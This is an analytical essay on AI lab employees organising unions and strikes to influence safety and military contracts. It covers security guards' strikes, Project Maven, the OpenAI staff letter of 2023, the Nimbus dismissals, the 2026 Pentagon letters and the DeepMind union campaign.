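Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home* that the possibility of a strike by security guards led Anthropic to tell its San Francisco employees to stay at home for two days in August 2026. The security contractor Allied Universal had warned the company of a strike, but the guards' union said it knew nothing about one.

About 80 security guards and union representatives met in downtown San Francisco on 2 September to authorise a strike, according to Jones (2026), in *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage*. They complained of low pay, poor training, understaffing and a lack of family health care. The guards protect the labs' California offices but work for outside contractors, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026).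 Thousands of them walked out on 18 September. KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) reports that they wanted a path to a minimum wage of $30 an hour, after months of talks with 15 contractors and other employers.

A guards' strike can close an office, but researchers can work from home and the training run continues in a data centre elsewhere. The strike could do more damage if researchers refused to log in during it. In return, the guards' union could offer the experience researchers lack in holding ballots, giving notice and bringing thousands of people out on strike.

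Researchers could help the guards with even a short strike. Suppose 300 guards protect the hypothetical lab, each working 2,000 hours a year, and they want $5 an hour more. The raise would cost $3 million a year. A single day's delay to the next model costs the lab $20 million, so the lab would save money by paying its contractor enough to cover the raise. The main obstacle is that some laws ban secondary strikes, which are strikes on behalf of another employer's workers.

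The data labellers who rate models' answers are scattered across many firms and countries, and a lab can often replace them or have another model do the rating. Electricians are in a stronger position because a lab cannot expand its computing power without them, and many already belong to unions. Chip workers could in theory slow every lab at once. In July 2024 more than 6,000 union members, by the union's count, stopped work at Samsung Electronics, which makes memory chips used in AI systems. The company said production continued as normal, but a highly automated factory can run for some time with few people, so a brief stoppage is weak evidence of what a long one could do.

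Scarce staff may not have long to make these alliances. Ordinary programmers have already lost much of their leverage. JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who wrote *Against Tech Oligarchy*, discussed this shift in their October 2026 interview with Jacobin. When programmers were scarce, most used their leverage to change jobs or get raises and never joined a union. Lab researchers are still scarce, and could use their leverage to help organise the people around them. If they wait until they need the guards and electricians, they will have much less to offer in return.

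### Unions that want the industry to grow

Many of those potential allies want more AI construction. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers and other American construction unions have supported data-centre projects because the projects employ their members, often for years. In December 2023 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a framework for the company to stay neutral when workers organise. Debs complained of something similar in 1905, after railway union leaders went to Washington to tell President Theodore Roosevelt that they opposed laws to lower railway charges. Debs blamed the companies' influence over union officials, but the members may have feared that lower charges would mean lower wages.

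A broad union could therefore vote down the limits that researchers want. Suppose its members are 1,000 researchers and 5,000 construction electricians, and that 60 per cent of the researchers and 10 per cent of the electricians favour a six-month pause. The pause would get 1,100 votes out of 6,000, or 18 per cent.

The IWW's founders had a partial answer. Their manifesto promised each craft autonomy in local matters. Researchers could hold their own ballot on a research strike, and the electricians would only have to agree not to help break it. The union could also start with demands that don't threaten construction jobs, such as cancelling a military contract or agreeing to outside testing before each release.

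A long pause in training is harder to reconcile with those jobs, because a lab that isn't training needs fewer new data centres. The union could demand that the lab keep paying the electricians during the pause. At $150,000 a year each, six months' pay for 5,000 people comes to $375 million, which raises the cost of a joint pause from $600 million to $975 million per lab. The researchers at each lab would then have to strike for about seven weeks, instead of one month, before agreeing became cheaper for the lab than holding out. Electricians who expected a decade of data-centre work might still vote no.

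## The case against relying on strikes

Electricians who want data-centre work aren't the only people who might vote against slowing AI down. The researchers might do the same.

### What the members would vote for

A union will press for slower development only if its members want it. In *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion from before GPT-5, a commenter who had talked with employees at major labs thought they were generally less concerned about safety than their managers, but admitted to having little data. Another objection in the discussion was that unions of police officers, dockers and fossil-fuel workers put their members before the public, so a union of AI staff would probably still want its employer to sell aggressively.

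OpenAI employees' threat to leave in November 2023 supports the case against relying on strikes. *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026) cites the threat as a sign that employees can have significant influence on management. But the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit had removed the chief executive, and the employees used their influence to reverse that decision. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that the removal put at risk.

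Other staff trust their company to be careful. Mikhail Samin, a campaigner on AI risk, has urged Anthropic's employees to stop deferring to their chief executive, Dario Amodei, on politics. Samin thinks Anthropic attracts talent by talking about safety in public, as OpenAI once did with its non-profit structure. People who joined because of that talk may see a strike as an attack on the most careful lab.

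A reply in the forum discussion argues that a company deploying powerful AI keeps much of the profit, while everyone bears the danger. Workers without shares might miss a raise if progress slows, but might lose their jobs if it doesn't. This describes data labellers fairly well, but it describes the researchers who could delay a model much less well, because they usually own shares.

After Coxon's resignation, Fortune (2026) quoted Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If Marks is right, the most worried people are also among the hardest to replace, which would help a research strike. It would help less in a ballot, because a new recruit's vote counts as much as a senior scientist's, and senior staff who count as supervisors have no right to union representation under American law.

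Labs also choose whom they hire. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* predicted that if safety-minded people get a reputation for wanting to slow the company down, hiring teams will start filtering them out. The commenter also noted that when cautious people move to a lab that takes safety more seriously, fewer remain at other labs. A union would then be most cautious at the lab that already takes safety most seriously.

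An association of like-minded people from every lab wouldn't need a majority at any of them. The Federation of Atomic Scientists was suggested as a model in the forum discussion. Its members helped persuade Congress in 1946 to put atomic energy under civilian control, but they did so by lobbying, not by bargaining with an employer. A minority can sometimes bargain too. In the Chamberlain example, a strike by 50 of 1,000 people was enough to win a whistleblowing clause, whatever the rest thought. The doubt about what members want is a much bigger problem for a long pause, which would need most of the staff.

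### Leaving instead of bargaining

Some people who think the labs are dangerous want worried staff to leave. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made this case in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had long believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He accepted that people inside a lab have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thought the labs' safety work was not slowing the race enough because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of getting the next model out. He also offered an alternative employer, LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

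People who organise a strike keep building models while they organise, and go back to building them if they win. That is hard to defend to anyone who believes the models might kill everyone. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that a person needs "a damn good reason" to keep building such a thing.

Employees who objected from inside their companies have often been disappointed too. New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A Chinese summary of the interviews, 不懂经 (2026), *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why are top AI researchers starting to desert their own companies?"), describes leaders who listened earnestly, promised change and then did nothing. Former employees are a biased sample, since anyone who got the change they asked for had less reason to leave.

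Alexander argues in "Against SURA" that such resignations help the less careful labs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a later reply in which Alexander says he thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace prefers the analogy of an AI safety company that starts building a doomsday device because a rival is building one and its own people are more upstanding, and asks whether its employees should stay.

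The two analogies differ because a Ukrainian victory would end the danger to Ukraine, while a careful lab that wins the race would still have to make a dangerous machine safe. Alexander's argument works only if the lab has a decent chance of doing so before its lead runs out.

The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected that anyone in a race can reason this way. Each competitor believes it is the good side and must get there first, so Alexander's careful plan and an openly nationalist one lead to the same behaviour. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, sided with Alexander. He argued that monitoring and delays set a company back, so it needs a lead to have room for them, and that if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Buterin's and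 Decker's points can both be true, because a lead gives a company room to be careful even though the desire for one makes every company hurry. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so staying at a lab looks much less dangerous to him than it does to Bengio.

Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argued that people who turn down safety jobs at the labs don't slow the labs at all, because the jobs go to equally able people who don't care about extinction and work on whatever helps release the current model. A commenter answered that labs sometimes leave these jobs empty or fill them with weaker candidates. The commenter added that if Halberstadt were right, careful people would be free to work somewhere more useful, such as METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's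 safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced that move, arguing that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

Halberstadt's premise weakens the case for strikes too, because a lab that can easily replace a researcher who resigns can easily replace one who strikes. But hiring 600 specialists in a month is much harder than hiring one, and Halberstadt also thought that resignations would have more influence if colleagues coordinated them.

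Resignations can also cause a union to lose a strike ballot. Suppose 520 of the 1,000 researchers at the hypothetical lab would vote to strike. If the fifty most worried people resign and the lab doesn't replace them, 470 of the remaining 950 are in favour, just under half.

Quitting has a better record than striking of getting public attention. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, reported a surge of concern about AI risk after Coxon's resignation, though lab chief executives added to it by calling for a slowdown in the same week. People may have believed Coxon partly because of what he gave up. As he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic. A striker waiting for shares to vest can't say that, but can still bargain by offering to return to work.

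Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed a middle course between racing and giving up, in which a lab would stop its frontier training runs, move the people involved to safety and product work, and resume training if nobody else paused. A union could reasonably ask for this, since it would set the lab back less than an open-ended pause. But Irving warned that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do. A contract under which lab A pauses only when lab B has agreed to pause has the same problem. B's signature is clear enough, but somebody would still have to check that B had stopped.

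### A cartel of labour

Economists generally condemn companies that agree to sell less so that they can charge more, and a union can do much the same with labour. Henry Simons, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *Some Reflections on Syndicalism* (1944) that strong unions are monopolies that raise their members' pay at the expense of customers and of other workers whom the higher wages shut out of jobs. This objection would be easy to make against a union of frontier researchers, because its members are few and already rich. On this view, anyone who wants the state to stop labs from fixing prices should also want it to stop their engineers from fixing wages.

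The usual defence, that employers have market power of their own, is an argument only for letting engineers bargain over pay. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to settle a lawsuit over pacts not to recruit one another's staff. The case for bargaining over pay is also weaker now that labs bid against one another for researchers.

The better answer for a union that wants to restrain AI is that the labs' work can harm third parties, which economists call a negative externality. When that harm is large, a competitive market produces too much, and a cartel that cuts production can make society better off. Suppose releasing a model a month early is worth $700 million to the lab and its customers together, but adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that costs everyone else $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a strike that delays the release by a month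 leaves society $300 million better off. If the added chance is only 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million and the strike leaves society $600 million worse off. Informed people's estimates of the dangers of AI differ by far more than a factor of ten, so they could disagree about whether the same strike would help or harm society.

An economist could accept this arithmetic and still prefer a tax on dangerous releases, or a law that makes labs pay for accidents. Either would address the harm without giving anybody control over the supply of researchers. Such a law is a better tool than a strike where it exists. Where there is none, the remaining problem is that strikers may agree to end the delay if the lab offers them a large bonus to return, which leaves outsiders with nothing. A union could guard against this by promising to strike only for safety demands, such as outside testing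 before each release, and to refuse any money offered instead.

Groups do sometimes restrain themselves without a tax. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the economist Elinor Ostrom, describes how fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. They kept the rules because they shared the benefit. AI staff would share the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe, but to prevent most lesser harms, they would have to make sacrifices for strangers.

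### Engineers without a mandate

A few thousand highly paid engineers, many of them in San Francisco and London, have no electoral mandate to decide what a government may buy or what the public may use. Alex Karp, chief executive of the military software supplier Palantir, made a similar argument in the *Washington Post* in 2019, after Google had given up a Pentagon project that its staff opposed. He thought elected officials should settle such questions, not technology companies. Palantir stands to profit when others refuse military work, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

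*The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026) reports that Google staff asked Sundar Pichai in April 2026 to turn down all classified work, because they saw no other way to guarantee that Google would avoid harms such as lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. This demand was broad enough to rule out harmless classified work too, which voters may well want Google to do.

Bengio also looks to public rules, although he distrusts the labs. At a 2026 summit in Copenhagen, he said that even well-meaning companies must do what their competitors do or disappear. CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition* quotes his conclusion that "the only way around is democracy", with rules that apply to all companies. In October, he and Geoffrey Hinton, another deep learning pioneer, joined 400 scientists in a letter calling for an international AI regulator and public disclosure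 of AI breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

The democratic objection becomes more serious as a union covers more of the industry. Defenders of the staff can answer that lab executives have no mandate either, and that people who decline a job don't forbid anyone else to do it. If DeepMind's researchers refuse military work, the Pentagon can still buy from OpenAI. But a union that covered every American lab could leave the government with no domestic supplier, and its refusal would then amount to a veto.

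A second answer is that staff action is only a stopgap until legislators act. Bengio partly supports this because he doubts that governments will regulate enough in time. He recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

A strike meant to pause training until regulation arrives might have to last for years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024. A strike could not pause training for that long if foreign competitors caught up within three to six months. A clause in a union contract could last long enough, because it stays in force after staff return to work. Staff could plausibly use such a clause to block a particular kind of military contract, or releases without outside testing.

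Staff who strike and say they are waiting for a law should accept the law when it comes, even if it permits what they had blocked. Individuals could still refuse the work on grounds of conscience, but a union that kept striking would be trying to overrule the legislature. Public opinion doesn't remove this difficulty. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* cited an old poll in which 72 per cent of Americans wanted AI slowed down, which suggests that a union might be popular. But the poll doesn't show whether those people want a six-month pause or a testing rule, or what they would give up for either.

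### Four questions that divide the positions

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how far an employee is responsible for what an employer does. Four others are largely about facts:

1. Has joint action by AI staff changed what developers build or sell? Lovely's case for using staff power now is much stronger if it has.
2. Can industry-wide unions win aims beyond pay, and can they survive repression by employers and governments? The syndicalist position needs both.
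3. What does the law protect? Staff who strike over a military contract may have far less protection than staff who strike over wages, and a sympathy strike by researchers for their guards may have none.
4. How hard are lab staff to replace, and how tightly do share awards and visas bind them to their employers? Tan and Redwine's Jacobin interview holds out the hope that tech workers can find new sources of leverage, but only through struggles at the workplace.

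## What AI staff have won and lost by acting together since 2018

AI staff have made a developer give up a contract at least once. In 2018 Google was working for the Pentagon on Project Maven, part of which used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build warfare technology, and about a dozen resigned. In early June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Within a week Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms.

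Google lost little money by giving way. The contract was worth about $15 million at first, and leaked emails showed managers hoping for as much as $250 million a year later on, which was still less than 0.2 per cent of the company's 2018 revenue. Google also only had to let the contract run out, so it broke no promise to the customer. It could have lost researchers by holding out, when every large technology company wanted more of them. Some senior people also shared the petitioners' worries. Lovely notes that DeepMind and its three founders headed the list of signatories to a 2018 letter against letting machines decide to kill people.

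The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. Lovely names Palantir as the company that took it over, while Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, names Amazon and Microsoft. These accounts are compatible, because a programme of that size has room for all three companies. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* mentions reports that American forces have used Maven for targeting in the Iran war. The petition changed what Google sold but had no visible effect on the Pentagon's ability to buy the technology elsewhere.

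The principles had some effect beyond Maven. In October 2018 Google pulled out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit them. It also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it may have expected to lose anyway. In February 2025 Google removed the principles' ban on weapons and surveillance, which staff had no means of enforcing.

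A walkout at Google later in 2018 helps show how the size of a concession affects whether staff win it, because the same people made several demands at once. On 1 November about 20,000 employees and contractors, by the organisers' count, stopped work for part of the day over the company's handling of sexual harassment. A week later Google stopped forcing employees with harassment claims into private arbitration, and in 2019 it extended the change to all disputes with employees. Staff had also asked for a seat on the board, which Google did not give them. That would have been a larger concession than exposing the company to some lawsuits, because it would have given staff a say in the rest of what Google did.

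### The threat to leave OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as its chairman, and he resigned the same day. Staff got no fuller explanation. Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back, but on Sunday night the directors hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, to replace him. A few hours later Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group there.

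By Monday morning about 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the board. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them all of jobs, unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. By that evening more than 700 had signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new three-person board, which kept only one of the old directors, Adam D'Angelo.

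People who walk out usually bear much of the cost themselves. Microsoft had removed most of that cost for the OpenAI signatories by offering them the same work, and its chief technology officer said publicly that it would match their pay. Staying was riskier, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and few people expected the sale to go ahead without Altman. Signing therefore protected the signatories' savings, whereas a strike over a military contract would put those savings at risk.

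The number of signatures also made the threat hard to resist. More than nine in ten employees had signed, so the board couldn't plan to continue with those who remained, and nobody had to fear being singled out for punishment. Union organisers can rarely count on managers to join them, but here executives signed too, including Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on the Friday.

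Meeting the demand would cost the directors no money, but they would lose their seats and with them their oversight of the company, which was the reason the board existed. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission of making AI that benefits humanity. But if the directors refused and the staff moved to Microsoft, they would lose the company without slowing OpenAI's research, most of which would continue at Microsoft under an ordinary corporate board.

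*Business Insider* reported the following month that few employees had wanted to work for Microsoft, and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. Many might have stayed if the board had held firm. But the directors had to decide without knowing about this reluctance, and a mass resignation was plausible.

The 2023 episode at OpenAI is the best evidence that AI staff can defeat the people legally in charge of them. It does little to show that they can restrain a lab, since the staff restored a chief executive and removed most of the directors who had tried to check him. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm's review concluded that his conduct had not required dismissal. In early 2026 OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon that many of its staff disliked, but no protest comparable to the 2023 letter followed.

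### Dismissals at Google in 2024

Since 2021 Google has supplied cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract it shares with Amazon. On 16 April 2024 a few dozen employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale to demand that it end the contract. Police arrested nine of them. Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 people, 28 of them the day after the sit-ins. The company said that all of those dismissed had taken part in disrupting work inside its buildings, while the protest group, No Tech for Apartheid, said that some had only been bystanders.

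Dropping Nimbus would have cost far more than dropping Maven. The contract was larger and still had years to run, and Israeli officials had said that its terms barred the companies from cutting off services under boycott pressure. The protesters could also threaten much less, because a company of that size could easily identify a few dozen people in a lobby and manage without them. The labour market had changed too, and Google had announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that current and former employees blamed layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry for their loss of leverage since Maven.

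Microsoft's staff got part of what they wanted in 2025. Small groups of employees had protested for more than a year against the Israeli military's use of the company's cloud, and Microsoft fired several of them in August after protesters occupied its president's office. In September it cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit but kept its other business with the Israeli military. The *Guardian* had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, which would have broken the company's terms of service. The protesters had kept attention on the issue, but the newspaper's evidence gave Microsoft a reason to act that it could defend to other customers.

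### The letters of 2026

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, employees of rival companies wrote to their own leaders asking them to refuse too, at least for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Nolan put the number of signatories at nearly 900 in March. Lovely's count in May was higher, at nearly 1,000 from Google and more than 100 from OpenAI, perhaps because people had kept signing. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy had "deserved more deliberation than they got".

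More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief in March in support of Anthropic, which was suing over the government's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American developer would damage the country's AI industry. They asked nothing of their employers, who had their own reasons to dislike a government power to blacklist AI companies. This must have made it easier for someone as senior as Dean to sign. Lovely observed in May that Dean had publicly criticised mass surveillance but had stayed silent about Google's agreement with the Pentagon.

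Google made that agreement in late April, despite the separate letter from more than 600 employees opposing all classified work. Its spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company was proud to support national security and still believed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The signatories of the first letter wanted similar limits, but they doubted that a contract permitting any lawful use would hold the Pentagon to them.

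The Pentagon had made it riskier for AI companies to side with their staff. Its 2025 contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were worth up to $200 million each. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government cancelled its work with the company and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. Google's executives faced no comparable threat in 2018. Meanwhile, companies had less to lose than before by ignoring staff, because signatures delay no work and only a few people resigned.

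On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter is evidence against the doubt that lab staff want anything slowed down, since some hundreds of them evidently do. But they asked a government to act, and no employer had to give anything up. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei (November 2026) then proposed a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

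The letter may have made it easier for executives to say this, but Coxon resigned after the letter and before much of the public debate, and nobody can separate the two effects. Executives also have a commercial reason to prefer a rule that binds everyone. The US Congress had passed no such law by early December.

### The union drive at DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff are trying to build an organisation that will outlast a protest. Two unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), had already started a joint campaign for recognition across Google's British offices. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* attributes the campaign to ordinary grievances, including the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations and worries about pay and disciplinary procedures. By November 2025 the unions had taken a case about Google UK to the Central Arbitration Committee,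 which can order recognition. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) is dated 21 November 2025, so it concerns an earlier application than the one the unions made for DeepMind a year later. The earlier case had not brought recognition by May 2026, when DeepMind told Nolan that neither it nor Google UK had a recognised union.

The campaign at DeepMind has a different origin. In May 2024 nearly 200 employees, about 5 per cent of the lab, signed a letter asking its leaders to drop military customers, *Time* later reported, but they got no such commitment. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) says WIRED treats the removal of Google's pledge in February 2025 as the start of the union drive. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, denied that removing the pledge was a compromise to keep the lab's research going. Lovely quotes him speaking of serious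 threats to democratic values and a need to work with governments.

In April 2026 the CWU asked its members at DeepMind whether to seek recognition, and 98 per cent of them said yes. (The union's press release, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), places the vote in May.) Google disputed headlines that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise, saying there had been "no vote to unionize", since only union members had taken part. AInauten's *Google DeepMind in talks with UK unions amid staff concern* puts the number who voted for a union at several hundred. If that means 300 people, they are between a quarter and a third of the London staff, which is a strong start but short of a majority.

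The unions wrote to management in early May. Besides the ethics body and the right to refuse projects, staff wanted Google to restore its old pledge and to end the Israeli and American militaries' use of its AI. One researcher told Nolan that staff could regain influence through a seat in ethics reviews, in deployment decisions or even on the Alphabet board. The 2018 walkout had failed to win a board seat. The same researcher thought employees' leverage had always come from "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough", a view close to Neil Chamberlain's.

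The organisers' main idea for putting more pressure on the company is a research strike, in which staff would quietly hold back improvements to Gemini. Nolan, citing the CWU, describes such strikes as part of the campaign, whereas Computer Weekly reports only that staff around the world are considering them. Liguori told Steinhorn in December that she wasn't claiming a strike was close. Because the plan depends on secrecy, outsiders could not be sure one hadn't begun.

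Secrecy would also make the strike hard for the union to run. A colleague who has promised to withhold a good idea could develop it anyway and take the credit, and the organisers could not reliably find out. DeepMind's staff are also spread across about a dozen offices in North America and Europe. *Time*'s figures for the 2024 letter imply that it had about 4,000 staff then, so London may have a quarter or so of the people who could improve Gemini. They could slow Gemini's development by themselves, but they would need help from California to stop it. British law may also fail to protect people who strike in this way.

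### Refusal, talks and the application for a ballot

Google had ten working days to answer the letter. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, wrote that he hoped the unions would not need the legal procedure. On 19 May management declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-funded conciliation service. According to Reuters, this opened a period of 20 working days, which the parties could extend, before the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee to intervene. Google called the talks "a standard next step" and said it valued direct dialogue with its employees.

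The two sides disagree about what followed. Chadfield told WIRED that management had refused to engage and sent staff from human resources and labour relations, who treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had acted in good faith from the outset and had listened both to employees who wanted a union and to those who didn't. Both men may have believed what they said. The unions had formally asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but many members had joined because of military contracts. A manager who discussed only the formal request could feel cooperative and still seem evasive to the union side.

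Another union, Prospect, which represents many engineers and scientists, announced an agreement on 2 November that lets it talk to Google's British staff in person and online, and hold recruitment sessions at sites including the King's Cross headquarters. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agreement covers more than 7,000 people and that Prospect had signed a similar one with Meta in September. Google said the agreement built on existing work with its own employee representative groups.

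The agreement is probably better evidence of the law's power than of the leverage of scarce staff. Three days earlier, British unions had gained a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit, with fines of up to £500,000 for employers who keep refusing. A union could now pursue most of what Google gave Prospect without such an agreement. If Prospect signs up enough members, it plans to seek recognition and a say over pay, flexible working and how Google rolls out AI. It would then be organising all of Google UK while Unite and the CWU sought to represent DeepMind. That is closer to the broad membership industrial unionists wanted, but the three unions could end up competing for the same researchers.

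On 12 November Unite and the CWU applied to the Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot, whose result Google would have to respect. Organisers emailed all of DeepMind's British staff the same day to urge them to vote. They told colleagues that they wanted collective bargaining and "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED also reported that they hope to set an example for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain.

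The latest reports disagree about how near the ballot is. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that staff would vote "soon", but WIRED reported that the Central Arbitration Committee still had to decide whether the unions had enough support, and that organisers expected a ballot in the coming months. WIRED's account fits the procedure better. According to the committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026), it first decides whether to accept an application, and it accepts most of them. The employer and the unions then try to agree on the bargaining unit, and the committee decides if they can't. No ballot order had been announced by early December.

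The bargaining unit may also explain a disagreement over numbers. Steinhorn writes that the union would represent 1,200 people, the same figure as for the whole London office. WIRED gives a figure of roughly 1,000 for staff in product-focused roles. Both could be right if the application leaves some people out. The difference would matter in a close vote, especially if the excluded staff were unusually supportive of a union or hostile to it.

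This could take a long time. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at one Apple shop in Cambridge, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) refused it recognition on 1 June 2026. At the same pace, DeepMind's staff would have an answer near the end of 2027. Britain has simplified the process since the Apple case began, so their case may be quicker. But AI labs release several generations of models in a year, and Google can keep supplying the Pentagon while the staff wait.

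The organisers have also learned from what happened to colleagues who protested openly in 2024. Two organisers told Steinhorn that they were inspired by a Serbian student movement that deliberately had no public leaders. Having no public leaders makes it harder for managers to fire the people leading the campaign or buy them off, but it may become a handicap later, because bargaining requires a named person with the authority to agree to terms.

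They don't expect staff elsewhere to copy their demands exactly. One told Steinhorn that American lab workers seemed to care more about AI's threat to human survival than about military contracts, and that this concern might start a separate union movement. The same person thought Anthropic's employees trusted their founder more than staff at other labs trusted theirs, though a few had become interested in organising because they worried about who would control the company.

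### Cheap and costly demands

| Action | Who took part | Main demand | Cost to employer of refusing | Result | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | More than 4,000 signatories; about a dozen resigned | End the contract | Lost researchers, harder recruiting | Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build weapons | Other companies took the work; Google dropped the pledge in 2025 |
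| Google walkout, 2018 | About 20,000 | End forced arbitration; staff seat on the board | More stoppages and bad publicity | Arbitration changed; no board seat | Google extended the change to all employee disputes |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 | Bring back Altman; replace the board | Nearly the whole staff | Altman returned within two days of the letter | Altman rejoined the board in 2024 |
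| Project Nimbus, 2024 | A few dozen at sit-ins | End the contract with Israel | Brief disruption | Google refused and dismissed about 50 | Contract continued |
| Microsoft protests, 2024–5 | Small groups | End work for the Israeli military | Bad publicity | Microsoft dismissed several people, then cut off some services to one unit | Other military work continued |
| Pentagon letters, 2026 | Roughly 900 to 1,100 on one; more than 600 on another | Refuse surveillance and autonomous killing; refuse all classified work | Embarrassment and a few resignations | OpenAI and Google signed anyway | DeepMind staff sought a union |
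| Brief for Anthropic, 2026 | More than 30 | Overturn the supply-chain label | None, since it was addressed to a court | No immediate ruling | Anthropic was still fighting the label in May |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | More than 1,100 | Government help to pace AI development | None | No law by early December | Lab chief executives called for a slowdown |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | Several hundred voted; 1,000 to 1,200 covered | Recognition; limits on military work | Possibly a slower Gemini | Google refused voluntary recognition | Application pending |

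AI staff have mostly won concessions that did little harm to their employers. Google's Maven contract was small and near its end, and the company's change to its arbitration rules did not affect its products. Staff have not yet made a developer give up a large contract that it wanted to keep, or delay a model. OpenAI's staff threatened enormous damage, but the company's executives and main investor wanted the same thing they did.

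These cases provide less evidence about strikes than about petitions, because none of these groups stopped work for longer than a day. A developer that ignored a petition with 1,000 signatures might respond differently if that many researchers stopped working. The list also leaves out any contracts that executives quietly turned down because they expected trouble from staff. The Maven protest could easily have led executives to do this for a few years, and outsiders could not have counted the cases.

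A yes vote at DeepMind would show that its staff want to bargain, but not that they can limit what Google sells. Managers will judge the strength of any later strike threat partly by the turnout. A defeat for the unions would be better evidence of what researchers want than of how much power they have. An agreement on pay and holidays would show only that Google could tolerate a union.

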